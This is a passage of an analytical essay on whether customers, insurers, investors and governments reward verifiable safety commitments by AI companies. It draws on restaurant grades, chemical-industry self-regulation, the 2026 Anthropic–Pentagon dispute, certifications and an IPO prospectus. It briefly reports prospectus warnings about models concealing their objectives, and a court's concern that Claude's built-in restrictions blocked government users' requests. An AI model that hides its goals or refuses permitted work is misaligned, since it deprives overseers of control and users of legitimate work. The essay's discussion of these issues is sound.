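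Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions in Los Angeles did fall relative to central and northern California. They accepted that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. The outbreak seems the better explanation, because infections were falling well before 1998 and Ho's team found no significant sign of spillovers. Ho's team did not re-examine the results on sales and scores, which still stand.

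The cards pass most of the five-part test. Public inspectors made unannounced visits, a bad grade reduced a restaurant's sales, and no owner could edit the card. Diners responded as the theory predicts, but nobody has shown convincingly that fewer of them fell ill. An AI safety grade could likewise win customers for a developer without making its models less dangerous. Leslie himself warned in a Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2005) that health insurers given report cards might pursue good grades even when the criteria weren't the best ones for them.

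The restaurants also provide evidence on what happens when disclosure is voluntary. In cities in the county that let owners choose whether to display the card, sales did not differ significantly among restaurants with an A, a B or no card. News reports had stressed that display was compulsory, so diners may have assumed that a restaurant without a card was still waiting for its inspection. *Incomplete Disclosure*, a study of another voluntary grading system, found that some A restaurants didn't display their grades. Its results suggest that the best A restaurants withheld theirs to show that they didn't need them, while weaker A restaurants and the better B restaurants displayed theirs.

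Brand names did not make the hygiene cards unnecessary either. Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, found that belonging to a chain gave restaurants a reason to stay clean, but that franchised branches tended to free-ride on the chain's good name. Hygiene still improved significantly after the cards were introduced. But checking it took the county about 75,000 inspections in 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project.

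### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The American chemical industry tried to earn trust with far less checking. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so careful companies suffered for careless ones' failings. In 1989 the industry's main trade association adopted Responsible Care, a set of principles and more than 100 management practices, and made it a condition of membership.

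*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how little the chemical industry's Responsible Care program did to hold companies to their commitments. A board member of the industry's trade association called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The program's codes told companies to reduce pollution but not by how much. Each company assessed its own progress every year, with no outside check, and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

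To see whether the programme worked, King and Lenox collected official data on toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals and compared each plant with others of its size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. Once in the programme, members improved no faster than other companies, and in some analyses improved more slowly.

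The finding of slower improvement is less certain, because it lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly and so looked dirtier by comparison. But King and Lenox found no sign that membership helped, even though the industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period.

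This is an example of the first row of the earlier table, with q and L near zero. A careless company gave up little by joining and got the same label as a careful one. King and Lenox compared such a label to a smoke screen because it hides differences that outsiders might have used to identify the worst companies. Joint pledges by AI companies carry the same risk. When every large developer signs the same text, buyers can't use the signature to tell them apart and have to look at what each company does afterwards.

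The programme tried to remedy this by requiring third-party certification from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

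These results suggest that audits alone may not make AI commitments credible. One likely reason for the results is that the codes covered management practices rather than pollution levels, so a plant could satisfy a certifier without polluting less. The promises had also lost much of their content. By 2002 only 25% of the programme went beyond legal requirements, down from 87% in the late 1980s, according to the trade magazine Quality Digest. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat showed that who pays the auditor can also matter.

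King and Lenox contrasted the chemical companies with American nuclear power operators, whose industry body also set standards and inspected plants. Twice, that body passed its findings to the government regulator, which then inspected for itself and in one case ordered a shutdown. By most accounts the nuclear scheme was much more successful, but it covered fewer companies, and regulation had reduced competition between them. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they overtake one another every few weeks, so each has more to gain by cutting corners.

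## Do consumers switch to the company they trust more?

The risk of losing customers could deter a company from breaking its promises, but only if consumers care enough about its conduct to leave. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in February 2026 offered an unusual chance to test whether they do. It was close to a natural experiment, in which an abrupt change that researchers did not arrange lets them compare behaviour before and after.

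The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to end the company's contract, and that Amodei replied that Anthropic could not "in good conscience accede". On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to run its models on the Pentagon's classified network.

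OpenAI's and Anthropic's stated positions were closer than the reaction to them suggests. According to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, the Pentagon had agreed to red lines for OpenAI similar to Anthropic's. OpenAI later published some of the contract's wording. As summarised in Mobile Marketing Reads' *Claude climbs to No. 1 on App Store*, it barred OpenAI's systems from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control, and from "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. Both limits have gaps, because a government can change its policy and surveillance with some constraints can still be vast. Critics quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* thought the agreement left broad room for military use.

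### One weekend in the App Store

Lee (2026) tracked the reaction for Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app use, in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. Claude's US downloads rose 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday, doubling in two days. On Saturday, Claude took first place in Apple's US App Store, and the number of Americans deleting ChatGPT was 295% higher than on Friday.

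Much of Friday's increase probably came before OpenAI announced its deal, so some people seem to have been responding to Anthropic's refusal rather than to the deal. But ChatGPT's downloads rose 14% that day, and Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, was also growing faster than usual. Something, perhaps the amount of AI in the news, was increasing downloads of all three apps. ChatGPT's downloads then fell 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday, which left them about 6% below Thursday's level.

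The 295% is the increase in daily deletions, not the share of users who left. Suppose an app has 100 million users, of whom 50,000 delete it on an ordinary day. A 295% increase brings the day's deletions to 197,500, or about 0.2% of users instead of 0.05%. Some of those people will also keep using the website or reinstall the app later. Lee's figure for ChatGPT's daily US users, which fell 2% from the previous week, gives a better idea of the damage.

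The anger lasted longer than a weekend. *State of AI 2026*, a later Sensor Tower analysis (Huang, 2026), found that deletions peaked in the week of 9 to 15 March, at about three times their average. QuitGPT, the group organising a boycott, claimed more than 2.5 million participants. According to FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, that total included people who had only pledged to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott on social media.

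Because Claude had far fewer users than ChatGPT, the same number of people switching caused a much larger percentage change in Claude's audience. Lee put ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times Claude's, so if 1% of ChatGPT's users had switched, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%. The Decoder's *ChatGPT bleeds market share as Claude posts explosive monthly growth* cites a February claim by Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that ChatGPT had as many users in Texas as Claude had in the whole United States.

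Even the ranking of the two apps depends on the data source. Huang reported more daily downloads for Claude than for ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March. But Digiday's *In graphic detail* cited figures from another analytics firm, Similarweb, that showed 312,210 US downloads for ChatGPT and 185,510 for Claude on 1 March.

One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose 775% on the Saturday, and by Monday Altman was conceding that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*. OpenAI apologised and published contract terms even though it had lost few of its users, so consumers may be able to embarrass a company into disclosure well before they hurt its revenue.

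### Did the new users stay?

Claude and ChatGPT both kept growing after March. The figures below come from *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (International Business Times, 2026), Huang, and *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026).

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users | Over 900 million in late February | About 1.2 billion in November |
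| Monthly visits to Claude's website | 203 million in January | 950 million in August |
| Claude's share of US chatbot users | 4.4% in May 2025 | Nearly 14% in May 2026 |
| Claude's share of web visits to AI chatbots worldwide | Under 2% a year before | 11.7% in October 2026 |

Visits to Claude's website quadrupled between January and April and levelled off from May. Claude looks much smaller when app use is included. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reported that in September no rival to ChatGPT had 10% of the combined web and app sessions on six chatbots. The boycott doesn't explain why ChatGPT's sessions became roughly flat in July 2025, long before the dispute, or why they started rising again in July 2026.

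We also can't tell from market share whether the people who switched that week stayed. Retention figures are more relevant, but they mostly cover other users. Rijo reported that six-month retention among new users of Claude's website had risen from 25% to 45%, but the data ran only to August, so that figure can hardly include anyone who joined after February.

YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* used emailed receipts to follow Americans who were paying for ChatGPT on 31 December 2025. Six months later, 80.4% of the 40,857 who had paid only for ChatGPT were still paying for it, compared with 72.5% of the 2,439 who had also been paying for Claude. Of those who started with both, 24.7% ended up with only Claude and 5.0% with only ChatGPT. This group clearly preferred Claude, but they had chosen to pay for it before the dispute. Many may have dropped ChatGPT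 because they needed only one subscription and found Claude better for their work.

Card payment data on 28 million American consumers show a similar pattern. The number paying for Claude grew by about 75% between January and mid-May, and the growth continued after a spike in March, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). ChatGPT was still better at keeping new sign-ups, though its advantage was shrinking.

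We can't tell from these figures whether the dispute had a lasting effect. Claude was growing quickly before it and kept growing afterward. That would have happened if the March newcomers had stayed, but also if most of them had left and better products had brought in others. To distinguish between these explanations, an analyst would have to compare the share of people who installed Claude between 27 February and 5 March and were still using it in the autumn with the same share for people who installed it in January.

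### Other reasons to switch

Trust in Anthropic's governance was only one possible reason to download Claude that weekend. Trump had just called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company", so installing its app was an easy way to protest against him. The ChatGPT boycott also began before the Pentagon deal. Geo News (2026) reported on 12 February that boycotters were objecting to political donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to the US immigration enforcement agency's use of a ChatGPT-based tool to screen résumés. Brockman had given $25 million to a pro-Trump political fund, and Axios found people who cited the gift as one reason for leaving. The count of ChatGPT deletions doesn't separate people who wanted to punish a Trump donor from people who thought Anthropic seemed more careful.

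Anthropic was also advertising heavily. In early February it ran Super Bowl commercials mocking OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Claude ranked 42nd in Apple's App Store before the commercials. According to 9to5Mac, it first entered the top ten on 13 February, two weeks before the Pentagon deal. Huang found that Anthropic's US advertising spending in the first quarter was nearly 13 times what it had been a year earlier, while OpenAI's had grown about ninefold.

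Rijo's report that only 0.46% of visits to Claude's website came from paid advertising doesn't rule out this explanation, because someone who sees a television commercial and then types in the address counts as unpaid traffic. Product changes also contributed. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* listed product launches among the causes of the growth in paying customers, which was steepest from late January through February. Lee mentioned a new feature for importing memories into Claude, which makes switching easier for someone with a long history elsewhere.

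Advertising probably doesn't explain the whole jump. Lee's figures imply that Claude had fallen below 20th place by 22 February, so the commercials alone were not keeping it near the top. Quiroz-Gutierrez, however, reported that it had stayed in the top ten. The daily changes also followed the dispute too closely for coincidence. The evidence supports a short-term effect of the dispute, but we don't know how much of that effect came from trust rather than politics or curiosity.

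### A visible stand and an unread policy

The refusal qualifies as a costly signal because it cost Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, and a company with no objection to surveillance would have signed. But it is evidence about only one decision, and consumers can't see what any AI model does on a classified network, so they had no way to check whether either company's limits would hold.

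In the same week, Anthropic loosened its safety framework, a public document that outsiders could compare with the previous version line by line. Claude's downloads doubled anyway. Digiday concluded, "The public, it seems, is responding to the fight it can see." Some users may have known about both events and cared more about surveillance than about the conditions for delaying a future model, and the download figures can't rule that out. But there is no sign that consumers rewarded Anthropic for a commitment they had checked, or penalized it for weakening one.

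Consumers may have been punishing OpenAI more than rewarding Anthropic. Digiday published scores from Pulsar, a firm that rates how positively people talk about brands online on a scale of 0 to 100. Anthropic's score rose from 61.2 before the deal to 63.9 after it, while OpenAI's fell from 55.5 to 49.3. OpenAI's fall accounted for more than two-thirds of the increase in the gap. Approving of Anthropic's stand also didn't always mean trusting the company. Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who wants government agencies to keep generative AI away from weapons, told the Associated Press that Amodei "caused this mess" by overselling the technology.

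When a costly stand proves popular, later stands like it also become weaker evidence that a company is careful. If the new subscribers are worth more than the lost contract, a careless company has a commercial reason to pick a similar fight.

### A promise that anyone can check

The Super Bowl commercials made a very different commitment, that Claude would never carry advertisements, as The Free Press Journal reported. This promise does well on most of the five-part test. Everyone knows what an advertisement is. Millions of people open the app each day, so someone would almost certainly notice a breach, and Anthropic couldn't drop the promise quietly because users would see the first advertisement.

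Keeping the promise also means giving up advertising revenue. Huang reported that the number of advertisements shown in ChatGPT grew more than sevenfold between March and May. But the promise is no harder for a careless company to keep than for a careful one. Anthropic can do without advertising more easily than a company that depends on free users because it earns close to half of its revenue from developers who build on its models, according to the press figures Rijo cited. That advantage doesn't depend on how thoroughly either company tests for dangerous abilities.

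Users can't fully check even this promise. They would notice a banner ad beside an answer, but if a hotel chain paid to have a model recommend its rooms slightly more often, a traveller couldn't tell from one plausible suggestion. Detecting the change would take thousands of comparable queries or access to the AI company's contracts and training data.

It is unclear how much a checkable promise contributed to Claude's rise from 42nd place to the top ten. The promise reached the public in a funny, expensive commercial during the most-watched American broadcast of the year, and nobody showed a similar audience an equally good commercial without the promise.

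### What people say they want

Surveys show that many Americans distrust AI companies, which a careful company could exploit. The Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,410 American adults for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* and found that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, surveyed 3,128 American adults. Given the choice, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, and 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. The survey also found that 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety.

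Respondents gave up nothing by giving those answers, which concern what governments should do and are a poor guide to what the same people will buy. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski and colleagues studied something closer to a buying decision. They showed 302 people AI systems with and without a certification label. The label increased both trust and stated willingness to use the system, and the effect was stronger when the stakes were high.

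In a choice experiment, respondents pick repeatedly between invented products that differ in features and price, and researchers infer how much they would pay for each feature. König, Wurster and Siewert ran one on personal AI assistants with more than 1,000 Germans and reported the result in *Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI* (2022). An explanation benefits the person who pays for it, whereas lower energy use mostly benefits everyone else. Protection against catastrophic misuse is more like lower energy use, which is discouraging for a developer that hopes to sell it to individuals. However, the experiment predates ChatGPT, and nobody in it spent real money.

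### What shoppers did with fair-trade coffee

Coffee is a better test because researchers have measured both what people say and what they do. *Do Consumers Care about Ethics?* (De Pelsmacker, Driesen and Rayp, 2005) surveyed 808 Belgians and found that they would pay an average of 10% more for coffee with a fair-trade label. Only about one in ten would pay the 27% extra that such coffee then cost.

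*Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, 2015) reports an experiment in 26 stores of an American grocery chain. The researchers put either a Fair Trade label or a meaningless placebo label on the two best-selling bulk coffees. They used the placebo because any new label might catch a shopper's eye. At the same price, sales were almost 10% higher with the Fair Trade label than with the placebo.

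When they then raised the price of the more expensive coffee by 8%, its sales held steady, but a 9% increase on the cheaper one reduced its sales by 30%, which would cut the store's revenue from it by about 24%. Buyers of the more expensive coffee could evidently afford to pay for ethics, or at least cared less about the price. The survey's average of 10% would have hidden this difference, and a seller who relied on it would have lost many sales of the cheaper coffee.

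The February dispute resembles the part of the experiment in which the price stayed the same, because Claude is free to download and most of its new subscribers chose the $20 monthly plan, which costs the same as ChatGPT's standard one. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) estimated that Claude's mobile revenue per American user rose from under $0.50 in September 2025 to $2.76 in May 2026. People do pay for Claude, then, but they could be paying for its abilities. To learn whether they would pay for governance, a company would have to run an experiment like the grocery chain's, showing a random half of new customers the result of an independent audit and the rest a bland notice of the same size, and varying the price for both groups.

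## Do business customers, insurers, investors and governments reward verified commitments?

A hospital that buys an AI model has more to lose than someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot. Suppose a leak of patient records would cost the hospital $10 million in fines and lawsuits, and good evidence about security lets it choose a supplier that cuts the chance of a leak from 1% to 0.7% a year. That evidence is worth $30,000 a year to the hospital, but only $1.50 a year to a consumer who would lose $500 in a leak.

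Organisations can also get evidence more easily. They employ security staff and lawyers, can refuse to sign until a supplier hands over its audit reports, and can include a right to cancel in the contract. These measures make a broken promise more likely to be discovered and more expensive for the supplier.

The same self-interest limits what business customers will pay for. If a terrorist used a model to help make a biological weapon, a hospital that had bought the model for its paperwork would bear a tiny share of the harm. The hospital therefore has very little reason to ask how the developer tests for that risk, though it has good reason to ask how a supplier protects its records.

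### What a supplier can show the hospital

Say the hospital wants an AI agent that reads referral letters and books appointments. It will probably buy from a software company that built the agent on a frontier developer's model. The hospital's security team sends a long questionnaire, and the software company answers much of it with certificates. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to audit firms, announced in a press release that it holds the three most relevant certificates.

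| | What it examines | Who issues it | How often | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Controls over customers' data and systems | An independent accounting firm | Usually every year | How the AI behaves |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's system for managing AI: policies, responsibilities, risk assessments | A certification body | Every three years, with yearly checks | Whether any particular model is safe |
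| AIUC-1 | An AI agent's behaviour and the controls around it | The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Controls yearly, technical tests at least quarterly | How the developer of the underlying model handles severe risks |

A Type 1 SOC 2 report assesses whether a company's controls were well designed on a given day, and a Type 2 report assesses whether they worked over a period of months. A hospital should ask for Type 2, because a company can have an excellent rule about who may open patient files and fail to follow it.

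ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard that lets each company set its own criteria for acceptable risk. That makes it worryingly similar to the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which certified management practices but had no discernible effect on pollution.

AIUC-1 comes closest to testing the product itself. According to Cabahu's sales listing, *axigetik*, it has 51 requirements covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Fieldguide described thousands of hostile test scenarios drawn from real incidents. Schellman, an audit firm, said that it gathers the audit evidence while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. AIUC also accredits the auditors and sells insurance, an unusual number of roles for one company. Cabahu and Schellman earn money from the standard, and Fieldguide uses its certificate to advertise,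 so none of them has much reason to discuss the standard's weaknesses.

In October 2026 AIUC and the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, announced a joint offering that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification and quarterly retesting. They called it the first comprehensive, independent review of "business risk" from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The Journal of Accountancy described it as a pilot, with a full launch expected in early 2027.

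Quarterly tests are frequent for an audit, but AI products change faster. Suppose AIUC tests the hospital's agent on 1 October, when it runs on Claude Fable 5.1, and the software company moves it to Fable 5.2 on 9 November. If the next test is on 1 January, the hospital will spend more than seven weeks relying on results for a model that its agent no longer uses. The hospital could close this gap by requiring, in the contract, a new test after every change of model.

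The hospital also has to check what each report covers, because it could easily mistake a favourable report on the booking agent's data controls for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, advised buyers to check the assessor's identity and qualifications, and to ask which safeguards the review covered and which it skipped. The advice is sound, although Desai runs Schellman and so has an interest in buyers caring about this.

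A hospital that follows this advice will still learn little about severe risks. The certificates it sees cover the software company and the agent, but the safety framework belongs to the developer of the underlying model, with which the hospital may have no contract.

### Do certificates win contracts?

Suppliers seem to expect a reward for verified commitments, since they pay for them and announce them. In November, BlackLine, which sells software to finance departments, announced that it was the first company in its category with AIUC-1 certification (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). But paying for certification doesn't prove that it brings a reward, since companies also pay for advertising that doesn't work. The advantage of being first also ends when a rival gets the same certificate.

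A certificate can also matter a great deal without earning a trust premium. Suppose the hospital rejects every bidder without a SOC 2 report, and all five remaining bidders have one. Having a report gives none of the five an advantage over the others, so none can charge extra for it. A sixth company without a report is rejected regardless of its price.

The US government's early dealings with Anthropic show how verification can give a firm access to a market. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts that the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret projects. In June 2025 Claude received the government's highest level of cloud security certification for unclassified work. A month later the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The clearance made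 classified work possible, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon wanted Claude rather than another cleared product.

Those checks covered security. Testing whether business customers reward promises about severe risks would require sales records that show how often the same supplier won contracts before and after an independent audit, at what price, and against which rivals. A developer's total sales don't show why customers bought. Kahn credited Anthropic's focus on safety with winning over big business, but the same customers may have come for a model that writes good code. Surveys of purchasing managers would help less than sales records because, as the Belgian coffee drinkers illustrated, people can say that ethics matters without paying anything for it.

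### Insurers reward what they can price

An insurer could reward certification directly by charging a lower premium. Suppose an uncertified agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $5 million loss, and a certified one has a 1% chance. Certification cuts the expected annual loss from $100,000 to $50,000, so the insurer could lower the premium by up to $50,000. With a discount that large, a company would be willing to pay $30,000 for the certification.

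AIUC's business depends on this calculation. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reported that the company had raised $40 million for a standard backed by insurance, and argued that "the premium becomes the audit". This works only if the insurer knows that certified agents cause fewer losses. Car insurers have decades of claims to learn from, but companies have used AI agents widely for only a couple of years. Until the claims accumulate, a discount mostly reflects the insurer's faith in the test. However, AIUC sells both the certificate and the insurance, so it loses money if its test is bad.

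The ordinary insurance market has moved both to exclude AI risks and to cover them. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. In September the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy (Recamara, 2026, *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*). An exclusion gives a business a strong reason to worry about its AI supplier, but it gives the supplier no reason to get certified unless the insurer waives the exclusion for certified products.

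Insurers cannot fully reward developers for reducing severe risks, because policies would cover only part of the damage. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a catastrophe might exceed the capacity of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Suppose a disaster would do $100 billion of damage and a policy pays at most $1 billion. A developer that halves the yearly chance of disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 prevents $50 million of expected harm a year. The insurer's expected payout falls by only $500,000, so it could not sensibly offer a larger discount than that.

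### Investors can read the warnings but not enforce the mission

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026, before a planned sale of shares to the public. Companies face legal liability for misleading investors in a prospectus, so its contents should be more informative than a blog post. The State of AI, a newsletter, observed that talking about existential risk had until then had few downsides for Anthropic and had even helped it stand out.

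Nolan counted about 94 pages of risk factors in a filing of roughly 300. The risks include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", models that conceal their objectives, and the possibility that Anthropic will become worse at measuring whether its models behave as intended. The filing also warns that the dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or drop purchases, or to demand extra contractual protection.

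Companies are mainly liable for leaving risks out. If Anthropic omitted a danger and a disaster then drove down its share price, shareholders could sue, but a warning in the prospectus would weaken their case. A company therefore has reason to list every danger it can think of, whether or not it plans to address them. Risk factors are also only warnings, so Anthropic could ignore all 94 pages without breaking a promise.

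Anthropic's commitments are part of its corporate structure. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. A company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, so outside shareholders can't force Anthropic to abandon its mission or to keep to it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

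Legal experts told Ortutay (2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*) that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. Outsiders could measure some of its promises, including a pledge of at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, but the harder promises are about how Anthropic earns its wealth rather than what it does with it. Sharma (2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*) urged investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would hold if the company missed a revenue target.

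Investors pay attention to some aspects of governance. PitchBook (2026), which sells research to them, scored Anthropic 8.0 for governance before the filing and expected the final score to be between 5.5 and 8.5, the widest range of any item on its scorecard. Its open questions were about founder control and the status of the trust. Shareholders need to know who runs the company, and they can find that in the prospectus without learning how the company tests its models.

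Anthropic's prospectus suggests that it doesn't expect investors to pay more for restraint. Mowshowitz thought the filing played down the dangers and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and noted that the company would slow development only if the whole industry did. Some of this may be because lawyers discourage firm promises in a prospectus. Still, if Anthropic had expected its caution to raise the share price, it would have advertised that caution more. The company's unusual governance structure did not deter investors, who had already put in $141 billion by Mowshowitz's count, but a business growing this fast could probably have raised the money with an ordinary board.

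### Employees see more than customers do

Staff can punish a broken promise that outsiders would never hear about, because they work where the tests take place. The State of AI described Coxon, an employee who joined Anthropic in 2026 for its safety reputation and later resigned. He told the Wall Street Journal that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. The reputation attracted him but did not keep him, as one would expect if employees check the promise after they arrive.

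One resignation can't establish a pattern. Court records offer slightly broader evidence that staff care about these limits, even at rival companies. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. Signing carried some professional risk, since OpenAI had just won Pentagon work of its own, but it is a much smaller sacrifice than changing jobs. Figures on how many candidates turn down one developer for another, and why, would be far more useful.

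### The Pentagon punishes a commitment

The Pentagon had used Claude for months with Anthropic's limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons in the contract. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include a right to "any lawful use". The Pentagon was using a contract to demand that a supplier give up a commitment, the opposite of how a hospital might use one.

Convergence among AI vendors made it easier for the Pentagon to press its demand. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic refused the demand and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The government banned Claude from federal agencies, barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic,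 and designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

The commitment was barely verifiable. On the Pentagon's systems, the limits were only contract terms, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It also could not see what the military asked Claude to do, so it might never have known if the Pentagon had accepted the limits and then broken them.

Two courts reached opposite results on the two designations.

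| | California district court, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviewed | The government-wide ban, the order to contractors and one designation | The designation under a 2018 supply-chain law |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Was Claude a risk? | No more than any other "black box" model | The Pentagon had "ample support" for thinking so |
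| Result | Anthropic won on almost every claim | The Pentagon won, 2–1 |

The California judge, Rita Lin, noted that the government had abandoned its main argument, that Anthropic had secret access to models on military systems. The appeals court cared more about refusals, and found that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority worried such models might shut down in the middle of an operation.

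Thayer (2026) argued the buyer's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. In his view, a supplier may criticise the government and decline its business, but one that keeps control over lawful uses of a critical product creates uncertainty that a military can't accept. This is a reasonable complaint about a product, and many private buyers would share it. A limit on surveillance protects the people who would be watched, but it makes the product less valuable to a customer who wants to watch them. Verification would reduce the value further for that customer, who might otherwise get away with ignoring the limit.

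The complaint justifies buying from another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but not ordering contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic, even for work unrelated to the military. She struck that order down, and few other customers could attempt one like it.

After both rulings, Anthropic remained shut out of Pentagon work but could sell to everyone else. Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's decision (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case it had lost, which was still open in November.

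### What the refusal cost

Anthropic has described the damage differently to customers and in court, though both accounts can be true. In March, *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) reassured customers that the "vast majority" of them were unaffected. In court, where Anthropic needed to show serious harm, it estimated that the full set of measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50% to 100% and its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

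Some losses are better documented. Anthropic lost its two-year Pentagon agreement, and a partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a rival's model for work with the US Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with what Anthropic called "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about being associated with it. They were worried about their own exposure to the government, not the quality of Anthropic's safety work. LightSource quoted a commentator who expected businesses to spread their work across several AI suppliers after the designation.

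Anthropic's total revenue nevertheless rose to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a later filing reported by Fortune. Revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter, immediately after the designation, and the growth rates imply roughly $33 billion for the first nine months of the year. The lost agreement, worth up to $100 million a year, is at most about 0.3% of that. A loss of $3 billion, one possible reading of "multiple billions", would be about 9%.

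The government made a similar point in court when it argued that Anthropic's valuation had risen. Lin replied that her order of 26 March had blocked most of the measures within a month, so the figures don't show what the full punishment would have cost. They don't show a reward for the refusal either. Claude gained consumers that spring, but its business sales were already growing quickly, and the totals don't separate customers who admired the stand from those who wanted the product.

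A smaller developer with $500 million in annual revenue would lose a fifth of that revenue if it lost an agreement worth $100 million a year, and more if frightened contractors also left. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. A developer that could lose this much has a strong reason to accept "any lawful use" and never announce a limit.

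## Can a company's effect on society be measured well enough to compete on?

Anthropic's limit on surveillance would have protected people who never bought its product. Other promises by AI companies concern outsiders, such as children, workers and the neighbours of data centres. A company that wants credit for helping them has to show what it changed, which is harder than showing what it spent.

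Suppose 2,000 people who lost their jobs apply to an AI company's retraining programme, and the company picks 1,000 of them by lottery. It spends $10 million retraining them, and a year later 700 have work, but so do 650 of the 1,000 it turned away. The programme therefore put only about 50 extra people into work, at $200,000 each, though the company could truthfully advertise that it spent $10 million and that 700 of its 1,000 trainees found work. The rejected applicants show roughly what would have happened without the programme, which economists call the counterfactual. Most claims about a company's social effects don't include an estimate of it.

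### Electricity bills near data centres

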